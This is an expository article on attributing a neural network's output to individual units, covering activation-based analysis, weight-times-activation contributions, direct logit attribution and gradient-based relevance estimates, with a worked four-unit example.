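# Attributing a Neural Network's Output to Its Individual Units

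## What it means to attribute an output to a unit

Attribution to units is a branch of neural network interpretability research that calculates a score for how much each internal element of a trained network contributed to a particular output. An element can be as small as one neuron or as large as a whole layer. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call attribution to units "component attribution", alongside feature attribution, which scores the parts of the input, and data attribution, which scores the training examples.

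### Units, weights and gradients

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into an output by way of many small calculations of the same form. A *unit*, or neuron, carries out one of them. It multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

activation = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

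The result is the unit's *activation* on that input. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero, so a ReLU unit's activation is never negative. Units are arranged in *layers*, each of which receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. The units between the input and the last layer are the *hidden units*.

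Training sets the weights. For each example, an algorithm measures the network's error, or *loss*, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. No engineer decides what a particular hidden unit will do, so researchers have to find out by studying the trained network.

Units also come in natural groups. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, one small pattern of weights slides across the picture, and the grid of units that share it forms a *filter*. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, *attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of ordinary units, called MLPs, process it at each position. There are far fewer groups than units. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for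 Pruning Language Models*, counts 336 attention heads and 250,880 MLP neurons in a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The *gradient* of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes by a tiny amount. If the gradient is 2, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. Gradients take little compute because a single backward pass through the network gives them for every unit. But a gradient describes the output's behaviour at only one point, and the output may level off or start changing in the opposite direction a short distance away.

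### Three questions that look alike

Suppose a network gives a photograph a high score for "zebra", and one of its filters fires on stripes. We could ask what the filter responds to, which pixels mattered for the zebra score, or how much of that score is due to the filter. These questions have different answers, and answering one may be of little help in answering the others.

To learn what a unit responds to, researchers search for the image that activates it most, or compare the places where it fires with regions that people have labelled. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, classify this work as "hidden semantics". It does not show how important the unit is, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. Their pictures show that a filter in an image-recognition network highlights red regions, but not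 whether redness counts for or against the label "fire engine", or by how much. Recording the unit's activation does not settle this either, because a ReLU unit's activation is never negative, while its effect on the output can have either sign, depending on later weights. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, add that a unit may be highly active on an image without contributing to the prediction.

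To learn which inputs mattered, researchers divide credit for the output among the pixels or words, often showing the result as a heat map laid over the picture. The survey by Zhang and colleagues usually uses "attribution" in this sense, but also applies it to a method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept, such as stripes, represented as a direction in a hidden layer. A heat map can show that an animal's flank mattered, but not which filters carried the information from the flank to the output, and two networks that work differently inside could produce the same map.

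Attributing an output to a unit means asking how much the unit affected it, but the term "neuron attribution" doesn't always refer to this. In Captum, a software library for attribution (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), "neuron attribution" explains one hidden neuron by the inputs that drove it, while "layer attribution" scores the neurons of a layer by their effect on the output. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) instead lists "neuron attribution" as a keyword for work that scores neurons by their effect on a language model's behaviour. Readers therefore have to check whether a method credits inputs for a neuron's activity or neurons for the model's output.

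### The choices behind a score

The statement "this unit has a score of 0.3" is incomplete. Leino and colleagues identify most of what is missing: a *slice* of the network (the layer whose units receive scores), a *quantity of interest* (the output to explain) and a *distribution of interest* (the inputs over which the score holds). Many methods also need a baseline. Changing any of these changes the question, so the scores are likely to change too.

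A network that sorts images into a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, but an attribution needs a single number to explain. The obvious candidate is the score of the class the network chose. Another option is the difference between two classes' scores, which helps explain why the network favoured one class over the other. Leino and colleagues took a photograph that an image network had labelled "sports car" and looked for the most influential units in one layer. For the "sports car" score, these units picked out the wheel and the side of the car. For the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the top unit picked out the hard roof. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) applies the same method to text, to explain why a language model fills a gap with "is" instead of "are".

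Attribution also depends on the scale used to measure the output. The last layer of a classifier or language model produces raw scores called *logits*, one per class or word, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. When a probability is close to 1, even a large increase in its logit barely changes it. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that moving a word from 99% to 99.9999% requires raising its logit by 9.22 with the other logits held constant, though the probability rises by less than one percentage point. A unit responsible for that whole rise would look negligible on the probability scale. Gradients also shrink, since the derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at 99% and about a millionth at 99.9999%. For this reason, *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*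 (2026) scores its features against the logit.

The choice of measure affects experimental results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured which MLP layers and which words mattered when the language model GPT-2 XL recalled a fact. The last word of the subject's name stood out much more when judged by probability than by the logit difference. Probability can also hide units that push against an answer, because a probability already close to zero has almost no room to fall.

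Instead of a class score, one can explain the loss, that is, how badly the model does on examples with known answers. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, score an attention head h in this way:

score(h) = average of (loss with h masked − loss of the intact model)

A positive score here means that the model does worse without the head. It also matters a lot which words the loss is computed on. Mishra studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Computing the loss on the final answer, the natural choice, leaves hardly any loss to attribute, because the reasoning text usually states the answer already and the model can easily predict it again. Removing heads according to scores computed on the answer left two 1.5-billion-parameter models 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points less accurate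 than removing the same number of heads according to scores computed on the reasoning text. The results for the study's two larger models were too noisy to show which scores worked better.

The units can be the filters of a convolutional layer, the attention heads of a transformer, single neurons, or learned features, which are directions in activation space that a second model finds. Adding scores across successive layers does not give a meaningful total, because the whole output may pass through each layer, and a sum over two layers would then count it twice.

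Dividing a network into smaller units does not always improve attribution. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with coarse pieces and then refining, but Mishra found a limit to this refinement. Removing one MLP neuron from a 1.5-billion-parameter model typically changed the loss by 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 change caused by a disturbance the size of a rounding error.

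**The baseline.** A unit's contribution is measured relative to a reference input, called the baseline. The usual baseline is a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe both as ways to express the absence of a feature. The amount to explain is the output on the actual input minus the output at the baseline. Some methods guarantee that the scores of a layer's units add up to this difference, a property called *completeness*.

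A second real input can also serve as the reference. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a language model continues with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" highlights the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with the same sentence in Italian highlights the parts that represent the language of the text. Zero has no special meaning as a reference in a hidden layer, where a unit may never be at zero in ordinary use. *Ablation*, which removes a unit's influence by holding its activation at a constant, also requires someone to choose that constant.

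**One input or many.** A score can cover one photograph, all photographs of cats, or everything in a dataset. Sheth and colleagues average over 384 to 768 reasoning problems to find heads that matter to reasoning in general. But a unit that raises the output by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half averages zero, the same as a unit that does nothing. How much this matters depends on the network and the inputs. Leino and colleagues switched off the units of one late layer of an image network in order of influence. The output fell almost equally fast whether they ranked the units separately for each image or by their average influence over the image's class. When they ranked pixels instead of units, the averaged ranking did much worse, as one would expect, since an object such as a cat appears in a different place in each picture.

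### What people do with the scores

Researchers often want to find the few elements that produce a behaviour so they can study those and ignore the rest. In pruning, they want to find the elements they can remove to make the network smaller and cheaper to run. Sheth and colleagues used their head scores to decide which 20% of the weights to delete from Llama-3-8B, an open language model. The pruned model answered 70.8% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, against 43.9% after pruning with Wanda, a standard method that ranks weights by their size and the strength of their inputs. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 65.4%, against 72.1% with Wanda.

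Editing means changing a few elements to change a behaviour. *RESCUE* (2026) tries to trace a language model's errors to a small set of connected parts and then repairs only those. Eswar and colleagues scored neurons by the contrast between harmful and benign requests, and editing the top-scoring ones made models refuse requests involving hate and crime. Editing randomly chosen neurons at the same depths did not have this effect. But different scoring methods produced refusal through largely different sets of neurons, so a successful edit shows that changing a set is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour is located there.

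Auditors want to know what a model relied on. For each prediction about a medical document, *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* lists learned features and their contributions so that experts can check them. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI apply attribution to harmful answers from language models. Their group's earlier work selected features by how much the features' activations changed after a problematic round of training.

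These uses tolerate different mistakes. For pruning, only the low scores need to be right, and the order among the important units hardly matters. Missing one unit that carries forbidden information is a much more serious mistake for an auditor.

### A network with four units

In a large network nobody knows the true contributions, so it helps to have a network small enough to read. Let one input x feed four units:

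A = x, B = x, C = 3x, D = x

and let the output be

F = min(A + B, 1) − 0.5D

where min(A + B, 1) is the smaller of A + B and 1. The input to explain is x = 1, and the baseline is x = 0.

| Unit | Activation at x = 0 | Activation at x = 1 | Part in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | adds to a sum that stops at 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | adds to the same sum |
| C | 0 | 3 | none |
| D | 0 | 1 | half its activation counts against the output |

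At the baseline, F is 0. At x = 1, A + B is 2, the cap reduces it to 1, and D subtracts 0.5, so F is 0.5. The change to explain is therefore 0.5. An ordinary network could contain this calculation, because for positive activations min(A + B, 1) equals ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1).

A and B are redundant, since either one alone would bring the sum to its cap. Real networks also have redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda compare it to an OR gate and mention "backup" attention heads in language models, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs a task. The capped sum is also a familiar test case, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues includes a version with two inputs instead of two units. C has the largest activation in the layer but no effect on the output. D is as active as A and B, but it lowers the output.

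Two of the three questions are trivial for this network. Every unit responds to x, which is the only input and so accounts for the whole rise of 0.5. It is harder to say how much of that rise is due to A and how much to B, even with the complete formula.

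## Reading units from their recorded activations

Early studies of hidden units used activations mainly because they were easy to get. Running a network on an input already computes every activation, so a researcher only has to save them. The approach also suited the networks of the 1980s. Most sent all information about the input through a single hidden layer, so recording that layer captured everything about the input that could reach the output.

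Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, notes that in the smallest networks researchers could often tell what a hidden unit did by inspecting activations and weights by eye. This became difficult or impossible once a network had hundreds of hidden units, so he used statistics instead.

### Clusters and components

The statistics start from a table with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input pattern. Each column lists the whole layer's activations on one input, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. If the network handles two inputs in similar ways, their points should lie close together.

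Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, recorded activations of this kind in NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. It received seven letters at a time and had to produce the sound of the middle one. The version they analysed had 80 hidden units and got 95% of the sounds right on 1,000 common words. On a typical input, about 20% of the hidden units were highly active and most of the others were almost inactive. One unit responded only to vowels, but most units took part in more than one regularity.

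To find the larger pattern, they averaged each unit's activation over all cases of the same letter-to-sound correspondence, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". This gave 79 points with 80 coordinates each. They then applied hierarchical cluster analysis, which arranges the points in a tree by repeatedly merging the two closest groups until only one remains. The main branches separated vowels from consonants completely.

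Some of that grouping could have come from the output coding, since NETtalk's output units stood for features of speech such as vowel height. Rosenberg's version instead gave each sound its own output unit, and the vowels and consonants still separated, with a couple of exceptions. The vowels then divided by where in the mouth the tongue sits and how high it is. From the hidden activations for ten vowels, he predicted textbook values of tongue position and height with a correlation of 0.96 for each. But he also found that English spelling already contains much of this structure, because vowels made in similar places tend to share letters, so the network may have learned it from the spelling.

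The two studies' trees differed below the first split. In Sejnowski and Rosenberg's tree, vowels grouped by letter and consonants more by sound, whereas in Rosenberg's, vowels grouped by sound and consonants by letter. The studies also used different output codes, averaged over different things and measured distance differently, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the networks.

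Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from the same table but looks for the directions in which the points spread out most. For each pair of units i and j it computes

Sᵢⱼ = sum over inputs of (activation of i − mean of i) × (activation of j − mean of j)

and finds the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, which are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. Each component is a weighted mixture of units, and its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of the variation it accounts for.

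In a 1989 report, Elman applied PCA to the hidden units of recurrent networks, which receive their own previous hidden activations along with each new word. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) describes the design, and cluster analysis of such a network grouped words by grammatical category. Crocker, in *Connectionist and Statistical Language Processing*, explains that PCA can still be useful because clustering shows which words are similar but not how the network's state develops as it processes a sentence. With PCA, one can plot a sentence as a path, word by word. In Elman's networks, the paths for sentences with singular and plural subjects differed along one component, even during a relative clause between the subject and its verb.

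Gorman and Sejnowski (1988), in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, studied a network that classified sonar echoes as coming from a metal cylinder or a rock, using each echo's energy in 60 frequency bands. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description that accompanies the data, reports an accuracy of 90.4% on new echoes with 12 hidden units and 73.1% with none, when the training and test echoes covered the same range of angles. Gorman and Sejnowski identified signal features that individual hidden units had picked out, and traced them to the weights between the inputs and those units. The features resembled those that human listeners reported using. These findings show what individual units detected, but the accuracy comparison measures only the contribution of the whole layer.

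One result from NETtalk complicates any attempt to explain a network unit by unit. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three networks from different random starting weights and found nearly the same tree in each, although the weights were completely different. They could not find units in different networks that had the same function, and concluded that the stable properties of a network belong to groups of units. A score for one unit only has to describe the trained network that contains it, but the score may not carry over to another network trained on the same data.

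### One unit at a time in deep networks

The table of activations becomes less informative when the network has more than one route from input to output. In *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman warned that hidden activations give a partial picture at best when some connections bypass hidden layers. Deep networks also have many layers between a hidden unit and the output, and a layer can have thousands of units. Many researchers turned to the simpler question of what input makes a particular unit fire.

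Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, treated it as an optimisation problem, now called *activation maximisation*. If hᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on input x, the method looks for

x* = the input x that makes hᵢ(x) largest, among all inputs with length ‖x‖ = ρ

The length of an image here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without the limit ρ, the algorithm could often raise the activation by scaling up all the pixel values. The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the algorithm repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the activation. It can get stuck at an input that produces a higher activation than similar inputs but not the highest overall, so Erhan and colleagues tried several random starting points. These usually led to the same picture or to a few similar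 ones. In networks trained on handwritten digits, units in the first layer responded most strongly to small local patterns, and units in higher layers responded most strongly to more complicated shapes.

An optimised picture may look unlike anything the network receives. The usual alternative is to run a large collection of real images through the network and display the few that activate the unit most. A viewer then looks for what these images have in common. This is quick, but it relies on the viewer's judgement and ignores how the unit behaves on the rest of the collection.

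Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the viewer with a measurement in *Network Dissection*. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. For each filter, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. The positions above the threshold formed the filter's active region, which they scaled up to the size of the image and compared with the marked region for each concept:

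overlap = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

Network Dissection measured how much the region where a filter was highly active overlapped with the pixels labeled as a given concept. It divided the number of pixels in both by the number in either, after adding up each count over the whole dataset. If the result exceeded 0.04, it called the filter a detector for the concept.

That is a lenient standard. Suppose a concept covers 10,000 pixels and a filter's active region covers 1,000, of which 500 belong to the concept. The overlap is 500/10,500, or about 0.048, so the filter passes, even though half of its active region lies outside the concept and it misses 95% of the concept. A "detector" in this sense matches a concept far better than chance but does not necessarily find every instance.

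Bau and colleagues used this measure to compare layers and networks. Early layers had more detectors for colours and textures, and later layers had more for objects and parts. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than those trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it.

A well-known example from text is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without any sentiment labels. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the activations whether a review was favourable, with a penalty for using many units. The classifier put most of its weight on one unit. Using that unit alone, with a single cut-off,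 they classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units.

These figures show that a reader can recover sentiment from the unit, but not whether the network used it. To test that, Radford and colleagues held the unit's value fixed while the network generated text, and the reviews came out favourable or unfavourable depending on the value they chose. Many other units evidently carried information about sentiment too. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a classifier did almost as well without the sentiment neuron, and that 100 randomly chosen units did better than that neuron alone.

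### From active to important

The most active units are not necessarily the ones responsible for the output, as the four-unit network with output F = min(A + B, 1) − 0.5D shows. PCA gives a second ranking based on activations. As x varies, C's activation varies three times as much as that of any other unit, so C accounts for 9/12 of the variance and each of the others for 1/12.

| Unit | Activation at x = 1 | Share of the variance |
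|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8.3% |
| B | 1 | 8.3% |
| C | 3 | 75% |
| D | 1 | 8.3% |

Both rankings put C first, although F does not depend on C. They also give A, B and D the same score. Cluster analysis would do no better, because C accounts for three quarters of the squared distance between any two inputs. Activation maximisation, with inputs limited to length 1, returns x = 1 for all four units.

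The main problem is that a unit's activation doesn't reflect its outgoing weights. A unit affects the output only through those weights, and C's outgoing weights are zero, so C has no effect. Shultz and Elman report the same reasoning from Sanger, who argued that a large activation may contribute little if the outgoing weight is small. Sanger's 1989 contribution analysis multiplied each activation by its outgoing weight.

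Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* shows how this can mislead. He trained a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units until it pronounced all 2,998 words in its training set correctly, including the exceptions. Yet cluster analysis of the hidden activations grouped "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", as if the network had learned only the regular pronunciations. Many exceptions were also misplaced in the PCA plot, partly because the first two components accounted for only about 17% of the variance, but Bullinaria also blames the neglect of output weights. When he multiplied the activations by the network's output weights and summed the results, the words with a long "i" separated cleanly from those with a short "i".

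The size of a ReLU unit's activation is partly arbitrary. If we multiply all the weights and the constant going into the unit by 100 and divide all its outgoing weights by 100, its activation becomes 100 times larger, but the network's output stays the same on every input. A method that compares raw activations between units can therefore rank the units differently in two networks that compute the same function. Network Dissection avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each filter, but as a result it gives an active region to every filter that responds at all, including filters with no effect on the output. NETtalk's units could only take values between zero and one, which limited the problem but did not remove it.

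Activations also don't show whether a unit raises or lowers an output, which is why A and D tie in the table. In an image classifier, a filter that activates strongly on wheels may raise the score for "car" and lower the score for "horse" with the same activation.

Later parts of the network may also stop responding to increases in a unit's activation. Once A + B reaches 1, raising A further doesn't change F, so doubling A's activation from 1 to 2 has no effect if everything else stays the same. Bullinaria describes a similar effect in his reading network. Its output units used a function that flattens out for large positive and negative sums, so two words could have very different hidden activations and nearly the same output.

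A unit that is always on poses a different problem. Suppose we add a fifth unit to the example with an activation of 5 on every input, and add that 5 to the output. It would rank first by activation, but it could not explain any of the rise in F between x = 0 and x = 1, because it contributes the same amount at both. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern, in which a very small number of activations can be 100,000 times larger than others yet stay nearly constant whatever the input. These values are necessary for the models to work properly, much like the constant b in a unit's formula, but they do not explain why a model gives different answers to different questions.

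Subtracting the activation at the baseline gives constant units a score of zero (5 − 5 = 0), but C still scores 3 − 0 = 3. In later comparisons on real networks, a unit's activation correlated only weakly with the effect of removing the unit.

### Random directions and changing datasets

An active unit may not matter to the network's output. Two further experiments also raise doubts about whether the inputs that activate a unit show what it represents.

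Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, looked at the images that gave a hidden unit its highest activations and found that they usually had something in common. Then they repeated the search with random directions. Instead of the activation aᵢ of one unit, they ranked images by a mixture of the whole layer,

v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃ + …

with random weights v. The top images for these mixtures also seemed to share a theme. This happened with handwritten digits and with photographs, and they concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents. If so, finding a theme in a unit's top images is poor evidence that the network has assigned the theme to that unit.

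Bau and colleagues tested this idea with their overlap measure and got a different result. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 filters in a late layer of a scene-recognition network. The rotation mixes the filters but preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by about 80%, so single filters matched human concepts much more often than random mixtures did, at least in that network.

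The results conflict less than they appear to. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether a handful of images looked alike, and people find resemblances easily. Bau and colleagues counted matches with a fixed list of labels across a large dataset, which is a harder test to pass by chance. Their result supports reading single filters in image networks when the reading is based on a measurement like theirs, but it does not justify naming a unit after its top few images.

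Bullinaria had found a related problem when searching for directions in the activation space of his 300 hidden units. With 160 words, he found a direction that perfectly separated the long "i" sounds from the short ones. He then assigned the same words to two groups at random and found a direction that perfectly separated those too. With more units than examples, such a direction almost always exists, whether or not the network uses it. Using all 511 training examples made the random groups much harder to separate, but the direction he found for the real groups still failed on new words that the network handled correctly.

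Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether a unit's meaning stays the same across datasets. They ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on sentences from several collections, including website questions, encyclopedia text and books. For each collection, they picked out the sentences that activated a given neuron most. People who read these sentences often found a clear pattern in one collection and a different pattern, or none, in another. A researcher with only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the pattern found there. The same happened with directions that mix several neurons.

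"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the effect to two causes. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow range of English, so a neuron that responds to something complicated may look simple when a dataset contains only one kind of sentence that triggers it. The second is that sentences with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, even if the direction itself has no simple meaning. This would also explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw themes in random mixtures of units.

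Labels based on activations are therefore easy to get wrong, but activations remain the direct evidence for what a unit detects, and an attribution score cannot replace them. The experiments above suggest that researchers can read activations more carefully if they use several datasets, include inputs with middling and low activations, and check whether random directions would produce an equally convincing label.

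Activations can also rule a unit out. A ReLU unit with zero activation sends zero along every outgoing connection, so it contributes nothing on that input if its baseline activation is also zero. If the baseline is nonzero, a unit with zero activation can contribute a great deal. In the example, if D's activation were zero at x = 1, F would be 1 instead of 0.5, and D would account for the whole difference from the ordinary case.

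## The first calculated scores, from weights and derivatives

Sanger's 1989 contribution analysis scores a hidden unit by combining its activation with its outgoing weight. Around the same time, other researchers began calculating scores from the derivatives of a network's error. Both ideas are still applied to language models under different names.

### Weight times activation

Sanger's score for a hidden unit, on one input and for one output unit, is

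contribution = output weight × activation × sign of the target

The target is the value the output unit should have produced. Multiplying a contribution by the target's sign makes the result positive when the contribution pushes the output towards the right answer and negative when it pushes the output away. If the targets are 0 and 1, the expression 2 × target − 1 gives the sign.

Shultz and Elman report that Sanger preferred the product of activation and weight to either alone, because a large weight has little effect if the unit it comes from is barely active. The product also avoids the problem of a ReLU unit's arbitrary activation scale, since any rescaling cancels out.

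Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk. He calculated a contribution for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input, then ran PCA on slices of the resulting three-dimensional array. A slice for one output unit showed how responsibility for its output was divided among the hidden units, and a slice for one hidden unit showed what it was responsible for.

Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks whose connections skip layers. They trained these networks with cascade-correlation, an algorithm that starts without hidden units and adds them one at a time, each in its own layer. Every input and hidden unit connects directly to the output, so Shultz and Elman calculated contributions for the inputs as well.

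In one task, a network received two whole numbers from 0 to 9 and a third number, and had to classify the sum of the first two as greater than, less than or equal to the third. PCA of the contributions gave two components in each of three networks. One ordered the answers from "greater" to "less", with "equal" in the middle, and the other separated "equal" from the two unequal answers. The hidden unit mainly separated "equal" from "unequal". The addition did not require a hidden unit, because every unit already sums its weighted inputs.

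On a harder task, networks learned to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point lay on, but PCA of their contributions did not separate the spirals. Shultz and Elman suspected that the target's sign was the cause, because each point has a mirror image on the other spiral, and multiplying one spiral's contributions by −1 could make the two look alike. They also pointed out that a network has no access to the target while it calculates its output. Without the sign, however, the scores no longer show which units helped the network get the answer right.

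Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, dropped the sign and made a second change. Earlier analyses had standardised the contributions, which means dividing each one by its standard deviation across inputs. But a weight w is the same on every input, so

standard deviation of (w × activation) = |w| × standard deviation of activation

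and the division cancels the size of the weight. All that remains of the weight is its sign, and the analysis is nearly back to comparing activations. Without standardising, two components separated the spirals except for 11 of the 97 points on each. This is a clear improvement, although Shultz and colleagues knew in advance which distinctions to look for.

Bullinaria uses the sign of the network's output instead of the sign of the target. This seems better for explaining a mistake, because a positive contribution then supports the answer the network gave, whether or not it was right.

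Bullinaria also compares each contribution with the total. Before the final squashing function, an output unit's value is the sum of its incoming contributions and a constant. If this total is 2 and one unit contributes 3, removing that unit would make the total −1 and flip the output. When one model had the fewest hidden units needed for the task, the output for every input depended on at least one contribution large enough to flip it if removed. With more than about 150 hidden units, this was not true for any input. In a network that large, every unit can have a small score even though the layer as a whole determines the answer.

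For a unit connected only to the output, weight times activation is exactly how much the output's value before squashing would fall if we set the activation to zero. This may not hold when another calculation comes between the unit and the output.

### Direct logit attribution

Transformers have many layers, but their design makes Sanger's product useful again. Each attention head and each MLP block adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which is a list of numbers for each position in the text. After the last block, the model computes the logits by multiplying the total by a matrix that has one column for each word in its vocabulary. Since the total is a sum, we can divide each logit among the components that added to the total.

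Take an MLP neuron with activation a that adds a × v to the running total, where v is its list of outgoing weights. If u is the column for the word "Rome", then

direct contribution to the logit of "Rome" = a × (v · u)

The dot product v · u multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. It depends only on the trained weights, so it corresponds to Sanger's output weight, and the score is again a weight times an activation. Researchers call this *direct logit attribution*. To explain why a model preferred "Rome" to "Paris", they replace u with the difference between the two words' columns. The score doesn't include the target's sign, which is consistent with what Shultz and colleagues eventually recommended.

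Most transformers rescale the running total just before the last multiplication, by a factor that depends on everything in the total. Researchers usually hold this factor at its value on the input being explained, so that the contributions still add up to the logit, apart from constants. But removing a unit would also change the factor, so its direct contribution only approximates the effect of removing it, even in the last block.

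A larger omission is a neuron's effect on later blocks, which all read the running total. Suppose an early neuron directly adds 0.2 to a logit, and a later neuron, which fires only because of the early neuron's output, subtracts 0.5. Their direct contributions correctly add up to −0.3. But removing the early neuron would remove both effects and raise the logit by 0.3. Direct logit attribution gives the early neuron a positive score even though it lowers the logit overall.

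The method is therefore most reliable near the end of the model, where few later blocks remain. An early neuron that affects the output only through later neurons can score close to zero and still be indispensable. The same limit applied to Shultz and Elman's networks, in which a hidden unit fed later hidden units as well as the output. However, direct contributions from different layers can be added together without double counting, because each covers only its own direct route to the output.

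### Replacing removal with a derivative

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, started from the effect of removing a unit. They gave several reasons why large outgoing weights do not make a unit important. Its effects on different units in the next layer may cancel. Those units may have small outgoing weights themselves, or may already be near the limit of their range, where more input hardly changes them. And if the unit's activation barely varies, a constant could replace it. They defined the relevance of unit i as

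relevance of i = E without unit i − E with unit i

where E is the network's error on the training examples. A large positive relevance means that the network does much worse without the unit.

Measuring relevance directly is slow because each unit needs its own pass through the training set. Bullinaria's reading network had 300 hidden units and 12,744 training patterns, so measuring every hidden unit would take about 3.8 million runs of the network. Mozer and Smolensky looked for an estimate that would cover all the units at once.

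They imagined a gate α on the unit's outgoing connections, which multiplies its activation a before the next layer receives it. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it has no influence. So

relevance = E(α = 0) − E(α = 1)

The derivative of E with respect to α, taken at α = 1, is the rate at which the error changes as the gate starts to close. If the error kept changing at that rate all the way to α = 0, a distance of −1, the total change would be

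relevance ≈ −∂E/∂α at α = 1

The backward pass used in training can calculate this derivative for all units at once. This requires no actual gates, because α stays at 1 throughout.

The estimate is a familiar quantity in disguise. The next layer receives αa, so by the chain rule a small change in α changes E by a times as much as the same small change in the unit's activation would. At α = 1 this gives

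∂E/∂α = a × ∂E/∂a

which is gradient × activation, applied to the error. The minus sign in the relevance formula only makes helpful units positive. If we put the network's output F in place of the error, a × ∂F/∂a estimates how much of the output is due to the unit. The implied baseline is an activation of zero, because a closed gate sends zero.

For a unit connected only to the output, the gradient of the output's value before squashing is the unit's outgoing weight, so gradient × activation equals Sanger's product without the target sign. For a unit further back, the gradient includes every route to the output. In the transformer example, gradient × activation gives the early neuron the correct total, −0.3, if the later neuron responds in proportion to its input.

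Mozer and Smolensky first tested the estimate on a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The first input, labelled A, matched the correct output perfectly, so the network could have ignored the other three. The table gives averages over 100 networks trained from different random weights.

| Input | Correlation with the correct output | Weight to the hidden unit | Estimated relevance |
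|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.15 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.23 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The true relevance, measured by removing each input, was 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the others. The weights instead followed the correlations, and the second input's weight was more than a third as large as the first's. The second input does add to the hidden unit's sum, but the network can do without it because the first input already determines the answer. Sanger's product measures how much an element adds, so it can be large even when the element's relevance, the loss in performance without it, is close to zero.

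The estimate picked out the right input but gave it less than a tenth of its true relevance. Mozer and Smolensky only needed the ranking to be right, since they wanted to know what to delete. The estimate was probably too low partly because a trained network's outputs lie near their targets, where the output function is almost flat. Starting to close the gate therefore changes little, even when closing it completely would do great damage.

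In the next test, a network had to turn its output on whenever the first two of its four inputs were on (the rule), and also when all four were off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule, which accounted for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another learned the exception, which accounted for the remaining one. Over 100 networks, the estimated relevance averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

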